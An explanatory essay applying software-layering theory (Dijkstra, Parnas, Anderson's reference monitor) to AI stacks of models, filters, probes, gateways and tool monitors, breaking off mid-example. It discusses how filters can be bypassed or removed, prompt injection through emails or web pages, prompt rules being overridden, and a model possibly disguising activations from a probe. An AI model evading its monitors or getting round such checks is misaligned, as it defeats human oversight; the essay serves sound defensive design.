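# Strict and relaxed layering between AI models and their safety monitors

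## What is stacked around an AI model, and what does strict layering mean?

Software can be arranged in a stack of layers, each a group of components that offers a service to other components through a defined interface. Under strict layering, each layer may use only the layer directly below it. Relaxed layering also lets a layer use those further down, but still none above.

Developers also build AI products as stacks, putting filters, monitors and policy rules around a trained model to keep its behaviour within bounds. There is no established literature on whether strict layering suits a stack whose upper layers are there for safety, so any answer has to draw on software architecture, computer security, safety engineering and the published designs of AI safeguards.

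### The model and its surroundings

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts using example text. Software applies the weights to an input and produces the output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in AI services, describes the model layer of such a service as a set of stored artifacts: the weight files, the vocabulary for cutting text into tokens, and prompt templates.

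Developers don't write a model's behaviour as rules. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) call such models learned statistical policies and point out that this makes it hard to express a human constraint such as "avoid medical advice" inside the model's own decision process. Further training can change what a model tends to do, but it gives only statistical assurance. This is a large part of why developers add checks outside the model.

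An agent is a model that calls tools. Its output can contain a request to search a database or run a program. Ordinary code around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back as new input, and the cycle repeats. A bad output can do more harm than it could in a chatbot, because it may be a database write or a robot command.

Several kinds of component surround the model in a deployed product:

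- Serving software loads the weights onto hardware and answers requests.
- A filter inspects the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known one, and is itself a model: it sorts prompts and answers into categories such as self-harm or hate speech.
- A monitor watches the model's behaviour and raises an alarm, escalates or intervenes. In the Grounded Observer, the system that Ramnauth and colleagues built, a second model judges the first one's candidate replies over a whole conversation and can have a reply replaced. (Since it can also block, the line between filter and monitor is not sharp.)
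- A policy layer holds rules, usually ordinary code, that decide which requests or actions are permitted.
- The gateway receives requests, calls the model and the filters, and returns the result.
- The application is what the user sees.

Authors divide the stack differently. *LLMoxie* (2026), a system for scientific software development, has three tiers, with model serving at the bottom, a gateway with governance functions in the middle, and agents and applications on top. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability, has four layers, ordered by distance from the model: the model itself, application logic and guardrails, human review, and audit and redress. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) divides the part around the model into a guardrail and policy layer, a layer that builds the prompts, and a user-facing layer. The number of layers depends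 on taste and purpose, but the schemes that give the model a place in the order put the safeguards above it.

### One request through the stack

PayPal's gateway is a good example because its engineers have published the details. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a single entry point to more than 100 models from several vendors. In September 2026, the gateway served over 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day. A request from a developer's coding agent travels through it as follows.

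1. The agent sends its text to the gateway with an internal credential. It never holds a key to the vendor's model.
2. The gateway waits for the whole request, because the name of the wanted model is inside the body, and hands it to a separate control service.
3. The control service authenticates the caller, looks the model up in a registry and checks whether this caller may use it. It also obtains the vendor credential and checks rate and spending limits. The policy layer at this point is a set of declarative rules: the gateway gathers the facts, the rules return a decision, and the gateway acts on it.
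4. On the same path, if the use case involves sensitive data, a data-protection filter examines the prompt. It combines pattern rules with a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. It can block the request, mask the sensitive parts, or swap them for realistic stand-ins.
5. A translation component inside the gateway rewrites the request into the chosen vendor's format, and the gateway sends it on.
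6. Serving software runs the model. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini this happens at an outside provider. Models with downloadable weights run on PayPal's own cluster, under serving programs such as vLLM.
7. The answer streams back in chunks through the translation component, which converts each one and counts the tokens. If the data-protection filter put in stand-ins, the gateway now restores the original values.
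8. The control service prices the request and records the spending. Meanwhile a metrics service receives a copy of the traffic and holds nothing up.

If the answer contains a tool call, the agent's own code runs the tool and sends the result back as a new request. A companion platform at PayPal controls which tools an agent may access.

This gateway mostly protects access, money and confidential data. By default, the model's answer has to pass through only the translation component, which handles format and metering and doesn't judge content. Filters for harmful content can sit at the same point in the stack. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a "guardrail" that combines content filters, denied topics, word lists and other policies for prompts and responses. It checks the input against the configured policies in parallel to save time. The developer attaches the guardrail by naming it in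 the call to the model.

### Where the rule comes from

A diagram of a stack shows its parts. In software architecture, layering also restricts which parts may use which others. This idea goes back to the THE operating system, built in the 1960s at the Technological University in Eindhoven to let many users' programs share one computer. *The Structure of the "THE"-Multiprogramming System* (Dijkstra, 1968) describes the system as a series of levels, each of which hides some fact about the machine from all the levels above it.

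| Level | Responsibility | What the levels above can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sharing the processor among running processes | How many processors there are |
| 1 | Moving data between main memory and a magnetic drum | Where the data physically sits |
| 2 | The operator's console | That all processes share one console |
| 3 | Buffering for readers, punches and the printer | Which physical device is in use |
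| 4 | Users' programs | |
| 5 | The operator | |

The order of the levels depended on what each one needed. The console software sat above the memory software so that it could keep its vocabulary of messages, which might grow large, on the drum instead of permanently occupying scarce main memory. The device software sat above the console software because a broken device had to be able to send the operator a message.

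THE had relaxed layering by the definitions given above, although Dijkstra called its structure a strict hierarchy. The buffering at level 3 worked in units of storage that level 1 supplied, so level 3 used level 1 directly, bypassing the console software between them. Still, nothing in THE depended on a level above its own.

Computer networks supplied the other standard example. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989), the official specification for computers on the Internet, lists four layers. The link layer moves data across the local network, the internet layer carries packets from one machine to another without guaranteeing delivery, the transport layer can add reliability, and the application layer provides services such as e-mail. A rival design, the OSI model, required strict layering, so software at each layer had to use the service immediately below it and could not skip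 it. The Internet's designers were less strict. Braden organised the specification by layer for clarity, but warned that "strict layering is an imperfect model" because many functions involve several layers.

### The rule and its relaxed variant

The usual textbook source for layering is *Pattern-Oriented Software Architecture* by Buschmann and colleagues (1996). The web page *Layered Architecture Pattern* (2008) reproduces extracts from it. The designer starts with Layer 1 at the bottom and puts Layer J on top of Layer J−1, up to Layer N, which does the job the client wants. A request enters at the top, each layer calls the next one down for subtasks, and the replies come back up by the same route.

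Each layer depends on the interface of the layer beneath it but contains no reference to the layer above. A lower layer can still send information upward, such as a report of a device event, by calling a function that the upper layer registered in advance. The lower layer doesn't depend on what that function does. A model could send an alarm to a monitor in this way without breaking the rule.

Belle, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2021), in *Systematically reviewing the layered architectural pattern principles*, found that published definitions of the pattern are loose and use conflicting terms, but the strict and relaxed variants are clear enough. Under the strict rule, layer *i* may use layer *j* only if *j* = *i* − 1. The relaxed rule requires only that *j* < *i*. A downward call that skips a layer therefore breaks only the strict rule, while an upward call breaks both. Belle and colleagues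 cite an empirical study in which skipping was extensive and upward calls were rare.

In *A Model of Layered Architectures*, Marmsoler, Malkis and Eckhardt (2015) define layered architectures mathematically. They treat a layer as a function from the services it uses to the services it provides, and a system as a set of layers with a list of connections between them. The general pattern allows any arrangement without loops, and the strict version is a single chain. One layer depends on another *syntactically* if a connection joins them, and *semantically* if, roughly, changing the other layer can change what this one does. Their main result is that semantic dependence always requires a chain of connections. So if no chain leads from a lower layer to a higher one, changing the higher layer cannot alter the lower layer's behaviour. The result covers only the listed connections, so it does not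 rule out an influence that the designer forgot to list.

### Why engineers want layers, and why they bend the rule

One reason is that engineers can replace what lies behind an interface as long as the interface and its meaning stay fixed. PayPal's gateway, for example, lets engineers switch the vendor behind a model by changing the gateway, without changing the applications above it.

Layering also helps with testing. Dijkstra's group tested level 0 first and added each further level only after thoroughly testing the one before. At every stage they ran test programs on top of the partial system to force it into all the relevant states. Once level 0 was correct, the testers of level 1 could disregard the clock that kept interrupting the machine, and one of them forgot it existed. Dijkstra argued that if the software had reacted directly to every possible sequence of clock and drum signals,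 there would have been far too many states to test exhaustively.

The third reason is that part of a stack can be useful by itself, which Parnas (1974), in *On a 'Buzzword'*, called "ease of subsetting". If programs are arranged in levels according to which ones need which others to work correctly, the lower levels can always run without the higher ones when those are unfinished or not needed. The paper's counterexample is a low-level scheduler that stores its records in the high-level file system. Nothing useful runs without the scheduler, so every useful version of the system must include the file system, which is usually complex and full of bugs.

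Engineers relax the rule mainly for speed. Clark (1982), in *Modularity and efficiency in protocol implementation*, called modularity "one of the chief villains" in the search for good network performance. To send a million bits per second in packets of ordinary size, a computer of the time had to send one every 4.3 milliseconds, but a program might wait 100 milliseconds for its turn on the processor. Running each layer as a separate program could therefore make communication far too slow. Separate layers also decided separately when to send, which produced unnecessary packets. Clark discussed going further than skipping layers, by merging part of the transport layer with the application above it.

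A layer in the middle doesn't have to be slow if it is designed carefully. One streamed answer can contain thousands of chunks, and PayPal's engineers wanted to avoid a network round trip to an outside service for each one. They moved the work on each chunk into the gateway process and left only the slower decisions outside. In their benchmark, which used a simulated model, the gateway's core path added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request.

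The other reason for relaxing layering is that some layers add nothing to some calls. The design guideline *Layering* allows exceptions for basic services that the whole system needs, such as printing. There is little value in sending a call through a middle layer that only passes it on. This is sensible advice for most software, but less so when the middle layer is a safety filter. A filter does nothing to a harmless request except pass it on, so in ordinary traffic a working filter looks much like the pointless layers that the guideline would let engineers skip.

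### Two promises

The strict rule makes two promises, and they come apart.

The first is that a caller cannot skip a layer, as it can in relaxed layering. This is attractive for safety because every request has to go through a filter placed between the application and the model, which is close to what security engineers call complete mediation. But writing the rule down does not enforce it. Belle and colleagues repeat an observation by Kazman and Carrière that no modern programming language has a construct for a layer, so developers rely on naming conventions, code ownership and the like.

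The second promise is that a lower layer can run without the higher ones. It applies to both strict and relaxed layering, since neither lets a layer depend on one above it. For an operating system this is purely a benefit, because removing the file system leaves a smaller system that still runs but does less.

If the safety measures are layered on top of the model, the same promise guarantees that the model works without its filters, monitors and policy layer. The result that Marmsoler and colleagues proved also implies that, if the model has no connection upward, removing the filter leaves the model's behaviour exactly as it was. A model that produces a dangerous answer underneath a filter still produces it when the filter is gone, but the filter no longer blocks it. Unlike Parnas's subsets, which lack some of the system's abilities, this subset keeps all of them and lacks the safety measures.

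A designer can soften this by making the route to the model depend on the checks. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when its control service is down (failing closed), but lets traffic continue when only the metrics service is down (failing open). The model itself doesn't need the control service, though, and nothing in a file of weights prevents serving software from answering a request that bypasses the gateway. A company that buys access to a model also usually can't order one that stops working without its safeguards. *LAAF* points out that the deployer's authority ends at the boundary with the model's provider, which leaves the deployer with the choice of model, the terms of the contract and whatever regulation requires.

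## Does a stack of filters and monitors obey the strict-layer rule?

Diagrams of AI products usually put the filter above the model. Height in such a diagram can represent the order in which the parts handle a request, their authority, or their dependence on each other. Layering is about dependence, and one part depends on another if it can't do its job without it. So the first task is to find out how the parts of an AI stack depend on each other, which the calls in the code don't reliably show.

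### Using and calling

*Designing Software for Ease of Extension and Contraction* (Parnas, 1979) assumes that every program has a specification stating exactly what a call to it should achieve. Program A *uses* program B if, in some situations, A cannot meet its specification unless a correct B is available. An engineer therefore has to read A's specification as well as its code to decide whether A uses B.

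Usually A uses the programs that it calls (Parnas wrote "invokes"), but the two relations differ in two ways.

A program can call another without using it. If A's specification requires only that A call B under certain conditions, A meets it by making those calls correctly, even if B is broken or missing. For example, PayPal's gateway sends a copy of its traffic to a metrics service and keeps running when that service is down. If the gateway's specification requires it to return answers but not to produce statistics, the gateway calls the metrics service without using it.

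A program can also use another without calling it. Parnas's example was interrupt handling. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and run a special routine. Most programs are correct only if that routine leaves the processor in an acceptable state, so they use it.

This matters for filters because the same gateway code can have different specifications. Suppose the specification requires the gateway to submit every prompt to the filter and refuse whatever the filter flags. Even a filter that flags nothing doesn't make the gateway incorrect, so the gateway calls the filter without using it. If the specification instead requires that no request for weapon-making instructions reach the model, a filter that misses such a request does make the gateway incorrect, so the gateway uses the filter. The first specification is much easier to meet, and a customer who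 mistakes it for the second has less protection than they think.

### Assigning levels

Once the engineer knows what uses what, Parnas's procedure for assigning levels is short:

- Level 0 is the set of programs that use no other program.
- Level *i* is the set of programs that use at least one program on level *i* − 1 and none on a higher level than that.

A program's level is therefore the length of the longest chain of uses beneath it. The procedure works whenever the graph of uses has no loops. If A uses B and B uses A, each would have to be above the other, so neither gets a level.

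Parnas had argued in 1974 that levels like these make it easy to run part of a system. Without some restraint, he warned, one may end up with a system in which "nothing works until everything works". The scheduler that keeps its records in the file system is a small example. Reasonable decisions lead to such systems. Managers encourage programmers to use each other's work so that they don't all write their own version of the same routine, and each programmer adds whatever calls seem useful. Parnas thought that some duplicated code was preferable to such a system.

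These rules describe relaxed layering. A program on level 3 has to use something on level 2, but it may also use level 0 directly. So any loop-free graph gives a relaxed layering, and the designer has to add strictness as a further condition.

### A stack with a text filter

Parnas worked on operating systems and on a program for storing address lists. Applying his procedure to an AI product is an extrapolation, and it has to start with a specification for each part. Here is a simple set:

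- The model, counted together with the software and hardware that run it, returns the continuation that its weights produce for a given text.
- The text filter decides whether a given text belongs to a banned category.
- The gateway returns the model's answers, except when the request or the answer belongs to a banned category.
- The application gives users these screened answers in a chat window.

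The model uses nothing else on the list, so it is on level 0. The filter, such as Llama Guard, judges a text the same way whether a model or a person wrote it. Its correctness doesn't depend on the main model, so it is also on level 0. The gateway uses both and is on level 1. The application uses the gateway and is on level 2.

This stack obeys the strict rule, since each part uses only the level directly below. It would still obey the rule if an engineer deleted the gateway's call to the filter, because the application would still use the gateway and the gateway would still use the model. The filter was never between the gateway and the model, so removing the call doesn't skip a layer. Strict layering stops the application from bypassing the gateway, but it doesn't require the gateway to run the filter, which is a matter of the gateway's own correctness.

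A designer can make the filter a layer between the gateway and the model. The gateway would call only the filter, which would forward approved prompts to the model and pass the answers back. Because the filter then uses the model, it moves to level 1 and the gateway moves to level 2. The strict rule would then forbid the gateway from calling the model directly, since that call would skip a layer.

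The drawback is that one component has two jobs, classifying text and relaying it. Parnas listed this among common design mistakes because sooner or later someone wants one function without the other. His example was the original proposal for Hydra, an experimental operating system, which built type checking (testing that data are of the right kind) into the mechanism for calling programs. There seemed to be no way to disable the checking where it was unnecessary or used too many resources. Parnas considered this a defect, though someone who wants a safety check on every call might see it as an advantage.

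But in another of his cases, the RC4000 system, programs could not synchronise with each other without also passing messages, and some users responded by bypassing the system's kernel to handle their teletypes. Building a filter into the route to the model makes the filter harder to remove, but it also gives people a reason to look for another route if the filter is slow or often wrong.

### A stack with a probe

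The levels change if developers replace the text filter with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe's specification is to flag cases in which the model is working on a dangerous request. It can do this only with activations from the model it was trained on, so the probe uses the model and belongs on level 1. This moves the gateway up to level 2 and the application to level 3.

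The gateway needs both the model's text and the probe's verdict, so it uses level 0 directly as well as level 1, which is relaxed layering. To make the layering strict, the designer would have to make the probe's component pass up the text along with the verdict.

So far there is no loop. But suppose the developer claims in the documentation that the model is safe, assuming the probe works. Safety is then part of the model's specification, which the model can't meet without a correct probe. The model therefore uses the probe without ever calling it, just as ordinary programs use the interrupt routine.

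If *m* is the model's level and *p* the probe's, then *p* must be at least *m* + 1 and *m* at least *p* + 1, which is impossible. The gateway and the application can't have levels either, because they use parts that have none.

The same claim causes fewer problems with a text filter. If the model's safety claim assumes the filter, the model uses the filter, but the filter still uses nothing, so the filter stays on level 0 and the model moves up to level 1. This reverses the usual diagram, but the levels are still ordered, so engineers can test the filter first and the model second.

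| Part | Text filter | Probe | Text filter, assumed by the model's safety claim | Probe, assumed by the model's safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 | no level |
| Filter or probe | 0 | 1 | 0 | no level |
| Gateway | 1 | 2 | 2 | no level |
| Application | 2 | 3 | 3 | no level |

In the last column, testing the model's safety requires a working probe and testing the probe requires the finished model, so nobody can finish testing either part first. If the developer retrains the model, both tests have to start again. Anyone who runs the model without the probe doesn't get the safety described in its documentation.

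Checking Parnas's conditions for letting A use B would have revealed this at the design stage. A should be essentially simpler because it uses B, and B should not be much more complex because it can't use A. Some useful subset of the system should contain B without A, and no conceivably useful subset should contain A without B. (*What You See Is What It Does* (2025), a paper on legible software, reduces these to two conditions, that A is easier to build with B and that no useful subset has A but not B.) A model is plainly useful without its probe, both to developers for testing and to anyone who finds the probe a nuisance. By this standard, the model's specification should not depend on the probe.

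### Removing the loop

When two programs, A and B, would each benefit from using the other, Parnas recommended "sandwiching". The designer splits B into B1 and B2 and places A between them, so that B1 uses A and A uses B2. Parnas reported that in one family of operating systems, sandwiching turned a structure like that of Dijkstra's THE system into one with more than twice as many levels.

Dijkstra's THE operating system could itself have benefited from sandwiching. It put processes on the lowest level and a primitive form of virtual memory above them, though each would have been useful for building the other. In a 2016 comment that opens a blog post also titled *Designing software for ease of extension and contraction*, Parnas recalled that Dijkstra later doubted this arrangement and came to think he should have split virtual memory, with one part below the processes and the rest above.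 Modern systems split it this way, with hardware translating the addresses and software higher up allocating the memory.

A developer can't split a file of weights into an upper and a lower half in this way, but can split the guarantees in the specification. The bottom layer is a model that is guaranteed only to generate text. The middle layer is the probe, which uses the model. The top layer is a screened service, which uses both and is guaranteed not to let dangerous answers out. This removes the loop because the safety guarantee now belongs to the service instead of the model, though the software may be exactly the same as before.

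*Property-Part Diagrams*, by Jackson and Kang, builds this idea into a notation. Arrows start from a property, such as "no dangerous answer reaches the user", and never from a part of the system. They lead to the parts and other properties that together establish the property. This one would depend on the gateway's code and on the claim that the probe flags dangerous requests, and that claim would depend on the probe and the model. A property's "exposure" is the set of all parts reachable by following its arrows, which are the parts whose failure might undermine it.

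The method can be useful in safety work. Jackson and Kang mention an analysis of a proton therapy machine, where the critical property was that pressing the emergency button inserts a beam stop. That property's exposure was far smaller than the whole machine, though still larger than one would like. An ordinary dependency graph would have connected nearly every part to every other part.

Koppel and Jackson (2020), in *Demystifying Dependence*, call questions like "Does module A depend on module B?" malformed, because the answer varies with the property in question. In one of their puzzles, a program checks B's result and switches to a slower, more reliable service if B fails. They conclude that the program's correctness doesn't depend on B's correctness, even though it calls B every time.

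Similarly, a gateway that fails closed refuses every request if its filter goes down. Keeping unscreened answers from getting out therefore doesn't depend on the filter being available, but answering harmless requests does. Keeping *dangerous* answers from getting out depends on the filter's verdicts being right, but not on its availability. If the gateway fails open instead, the filter must be both available and right to keep dangerous answers from getting out.

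Stating which property each part relies on removes a circular dependency only when the two parts rely on each other for different properties. Suppose one team argues that the model won't misbehave because the probe would catch it, and another argues that the probe works because the model doesn't disguise its activations. If the only reason to think the model won't disguise its activations is that the probe would catch it, the reasoning is circular, and the teams need independent evidence for one of the claims.

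Writing down each layer's assumptions lets an engineer at least look for circular ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, proposes guardrails that work outside the model's weights and independently of the underlying model. Assume-guarantee contracts connect the layers by listing what each one guarantees and what it assumes.

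### Chains of processing steps

Many accounts of AI safeguards describe a pipeline rather than layers in Parnas's sense. Ramnauth and colleagues report that industry has converged on a sequence of input moderation, routing by intent, structured decoding (which constrains the form of the output) and output monitoring, followed by further checks for agents. The simplest version is an input filter, a model and an output filter.

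Parnas warned against building systems as chains in which each component receives data, processes it, changes its format and passes it on. His example was a payroll program with a component that sorts the input. If the firm starts to supply sorted input, that component is no longer needed, but the next one still needs its output format. Removing the component may mean writing a new program just to convert formats, and it may be almost as efficient to keep sorting data that is already sorted.

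A plain text filter doesn't have this problem. It outputs the same text it receives, so engineers can remove it and the next component will run as before. This agrees with Parnas's advice that designers should, as far as possible, hide even the presence or absence of a component from the others. This makes the system flexible, but it also means that when a safety filter is missing, no other part will fail or even behave oddly.

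Some filters do change the data. PayPal's, for example, replaces sensitive values with invented stand-ins. If someone removed only the step that restores the originals, users would see the invented values and complain. The coupling Parnas warned about is useful here because it makes a missing part easy to notice. Designers can get a similar effect by declaring the dependencies. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents in simulated control rooms, gives its guardrails a fixed order and rejects at startup any configuration that enables one without its prerequisites.

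His deeper objection was that a chain leads designers to think in steps. A flowchart shows the order in which components run, which may have little to do with which components depend on others. For example, an input filter runs before the model and an output filter runs after it, but if their developers trained them separately, none of the three uses another, so all belong on level 0.

### The virtual machine condition

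Parnas instead proposed thinking of each level as a virtual machine. The designer starts with the machine at hand and uses it to build a few new operations. Programs on the next level use these operations as if they were built in, and build more from them.

He added the condition that the resources implementing the new operations must be unavailable to users of the new machine. If users can still reach those resources, he wrote, the concept breaks down and complications follow. He blamed this for the failure of some attempts to build virtual machines out of macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer pieces of code. Programmers using the macros had to avoid disturbing whatever the expanded code was using, but nothing enforced this.

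The condition also explains his remark that one can lose capabilities but not gain them as one goes up the levels. The hardware can already do everything. Higher levels make some things more convenient, but they also use up resources, which makes other things impossible.

A screened AI service fits this description well. The raw model can produce anything its weights allow. The gateway uses the raw model to build a new operation, "answer this request, with screening", and the application should have access to that operation and nothing underneath it. In practice, the application has no credential for the model and no network route to it.

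The virtual machine condition is much stricter than the rules for assigning levels. In the first worked example, it would forbid a direct connection from the application to the model, which would let the application bypass the filter. Parnas's levels would not show this bypass, because adding the connection creates no loop and leaves every level unchanged, with the application still on level 2.

### Three faults

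A stack can therefore go wrong in three separate ways, and relaxed layering permits only one of them.

| Fault | Example | Under strict layering | Under relaxed layering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer skipping | The application calls the model directly, past the gateway | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Upward dependence | The model's safety claim assumes a probe on a higher level | Forbidden | Forbidden |
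| Reliance on another layer's internals | A monitor reads activations that the model's interface doesn't offer | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Software engineers don't usually treat layer skipping as a serious problem. After reviewing the literature and several open-source systems, Belle and colleagues rewrote the layering rule as a ranking. Calls to the layer directly below are the most desirable, skip-calls are generally acceptable, calls within a layer are tolerable, and back-calls (calls to a higher layer) should be avoided. When the middle layer is a safety check, this ranking is a bad guide to how much harm a violation does.

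The number of layers a call crosses doesn't determine whether it relies on internals. A probe can sit directly above the model and still depend on details that no interface guarantees. Belle and colleagues describe a scale from the pattern's textbook authors. In a black-box design, the upper layer can access only a single flat interface. In a gray-box design, it can also identify and address each component in the lower layer, but can't access the components' internals. In a white-box design, it can access those internals, which amounts to not enforcing the interface at all. Relaxed layering lets a component use more layers, but doesn't give it access to their internals.

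What counts as internal is partly up to the designer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a monitoring layer that works from explicit data such as candidate plans, trajectories and control commands. It uses the model's internal embeddings (its numerical representations) only if the designer has explicitly exposed them, partly to reduce the failures that the monitor and the model would share. If a model's provider publishes the activations as part of the interface and commits to keeping their meaning stable, a probe that reads them no longer counts as reading internals. That commitment would be hard to keep, because activations change with every round of training.

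Engineers can measure some of these violations with the indices for skip-calls and back-calls that Sarkar, Rama and Ramachandran published in *Discovery of architectural layers and measurement of layering violations in source code* (2009). In an AI product, a skip-call index could detect an application that contacts the model directly, provided the analysis covers the application's code and someone has specified that the gateway belongs in between. Upward dependence is harder to detect. Koppel and Jackson point out that engineers can't, in general, determine what depends on what from source code alone, because the answer depends on which property they care about. In the looped stack, the model never calls the probe, so a back-call index would not register a violation.

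## Should a safety monitor sit above the model or beneath it?

Parnas's rules for assigning levels place a text filter beside the model and a probe above it. Security engineers, however, usually put the checking component at the bottom of the system, beneath the programs it checks. The two traditions use "above" and "below" for different relations, so anyone deciding where a safety monitor should go has to say which relation they mean.

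### Kinds of hierarchy

Parnas complained in 1974 that "hierarchical structure" had become a term of praise for operating systems. A determined author can always find some loop-free relation between the parts of a system, or treat the whole system as a single part on a single level. Calling a system hierarchical therefore conveys nothing until someone names the parts and the relation. He found several relations behind the word, including these:

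| Relation | Which part is lower | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| "uses" | The one that the other needs in order to be correct | Programs in the THE system |
| "gives work to" | The one that receives the requests | Processes in the THE system |
| "allocates memory to" | The one that receives the memory | The RC4000 system |
| "can be accessed by" | The one with more protection | Multics |

In the THE operating system, the relations "uses" and "gives work to" happened to put the levels in the same order. Some people drew general lessons from this coincidence, for example that every extra level must add another queue.

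Earlier operating systems had one level of protection for the supervisor and another for users' programs. Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT, generalised this to a series of rings, with the data and procedures most critical to the whole system in the inner rings. A procedure in an inner ring could access anything further out, while the system tightly controlled transfers inward. Programs in inner rings could also call programs further out, so the best-protected part of the system could depend on a less protected part.

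A safety monitor can likewise hold different positions in the uses and protection hierarchies. A probe is above the model in the uses hierarchy but belongs below it in the protection hierarchy, because the model shouldn't be able to alter it or switch it off. A rule about one hierarchy doesn't guarantee anything about the other. For example, strict layering by use doesn't stop a component from tampering with its neighbour, and a ring diagram doesn't show that the innermost ring relies on something outside it.

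Parnas saw no advantage in forcing access rights into a hierarchy. If part A should have access only to B, B only to C, and C only to A, a rule that demands levels forces the designer to treat all three as one part. He preferred to keep the number of permitted accesses small. In an AI stack, a full set of rings would give the innermost monitor access to everything outside it, including data it doesn't need, so a short list of permitted connections may be the better design.

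### The reference monitor

The classic account of a checker at the bottom is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual practice was to put a barrier around the machine and give everyone inside it the same clearance. This doesn't help against a malicious user who is allowed to log in and can write and run programs. The study's panel concluded that the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs.

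Anderson's scheme has *subjects*, such as users and programs, and *objects*, such as files, devices and other programs. A table with a row for each subject and a column for each object lists what the subject may do with the object, such as read, write or execute it. The reference monitor checks every reference that a subject makes against this table. The hardware and software that implement it must meet three requirements:

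- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson added that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. Every exemption therefore enlarges the part of the system that has to be trustworthy.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed this test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system handled input and output on the program's behalf with the confinement switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several teams of testers had already broken into it.

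The panel thought a similar Honeywell machine could still host a reasonably secure query system if users could only send queries and not program it. The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent whose only tool looks up opening hours is fairly easy to contain, but one that can run any command can do general programming.

Anderson also doubted the value of testing security by attacking it. Such tests can reveal particular flaws, but finding none doesn't show that the system is secure. The same applies to teams that test AI safeguards by attacking them.

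Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, listed five design principles from that project. One was to check every access to every object for current authority, a requirement called complete mediation. Because the authority must be current, a system that remembers earlier decisions to save time needs a way to update them when someone's authority changes.

Another principle was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. Mistakes are easier to notice this way, because an error in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate and someone soon complains, while an error in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. Content filters for AI mostly work by exclusion, since they pass whatever they don't flag.

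### The model as resource and as client

An operating system's kernel sits beneath ordinary programs in both senses. A program needs the kernel to open a file, and it cannot alter the kernel. When this comparison is applied to AI, which part corresponds to the program depends on the threat.

If the danger comes from the user, for example someone who wants help making a weapon, the user is the subject and the model is the object. The check belongs between them, above the model, where most filters are.

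If the model is the danger, it is the subject, and the objects are the files, mailboxes and bank accounts that its tools can reach. The model may make a mistake, pursue something its user didn't want, or follow instructions that a stranger planted in a web page or an email (prompt injection). The check then belongs between the model and its tools, with the model as the untrusted client above it. A filter on the user's request is in the wrong place, because a request such as "summarise my inbox" is harmless and the trouble starts only when the model reads the messages.

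An agent that faces both threats needs both checks, one above the model and one beneath it. Anderson's scheme allows this because a subject that other subjects can access is also an object.

In a layered system, a layer can run without the layers above it. A safety filter above the model is therefore easy to remove, and the model then runs unprotected. A monitor beneath the model guards the tools the model uses, so removing the model leaves nothing dangerous running. If the owner installs a different model, the same monitor applies to it.

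Multics offered its users something similar, which Saltzer called a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs could access its data, and other programs could enter it only at designated points. A monitor and the tools behind it can form such a subsystem, with the tool call as the entry point.

The protection covers only those tools, however. The model can still do harm through what it writes to the user, and anyone who has the weights can run them with other tools. A monitor beneath the model therefore supplements a filter above it.

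### Rules that the model reads

Many developers try to control an agent by writing rules into its prompt, such as an instruction to stay within one folder. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, judged this and other defences by Anderson's three requirements. These are some of their verdicts:

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | No | No | No |
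| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Code that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Data-flow control, as in CaMeL | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model might not follow a rule in its prompt. The rule also arrives in the same input as the untrusted data it should govern, so the data can override it. The rule's effect depends on a neural network that nobody can fully inspect. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules make an agent more usable but do not enforce a policy.

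They trace the problem to agent designers treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating-system designers assume that a running program may be hostile. Of 116 protection and management mechanisms they took from operating-system textbooks, 65 had no counterpart in the agents they studied.

Placing a check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. In tests on three coding agents, Li and colleagues found that restrictions applied to individual tools, so a limit on one tool did not bind another that could reach the same files. The tool-call checker in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) covers only calls made through the client software it instruments. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes rules under which a model can suggest a high-risk action but has no final authority to release it. The paper assumes complete mediation, meaning that every such action passes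 through the check, and the deployment's owner has to enforce this with credentials, network rules and similar controls.

A monitor can cover more routes if it sits lower. *Kairos* (2026) puts it at the boundary where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. But events at this level probably reveal less about what the agent is doing. A tool call may show that the agent is trying to pay an invoice, while the traffic beneath it is a series of network messages.

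### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL is a defense against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work among a planner, a quarantined model and an interpreter. The planner is a language model that turns the user's request into a plan, written as a program in restricted Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy at every tool call.

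For example, a user might ask her agent to find the plumber's quote in her inbox and email the amount to her landlord, Ana.

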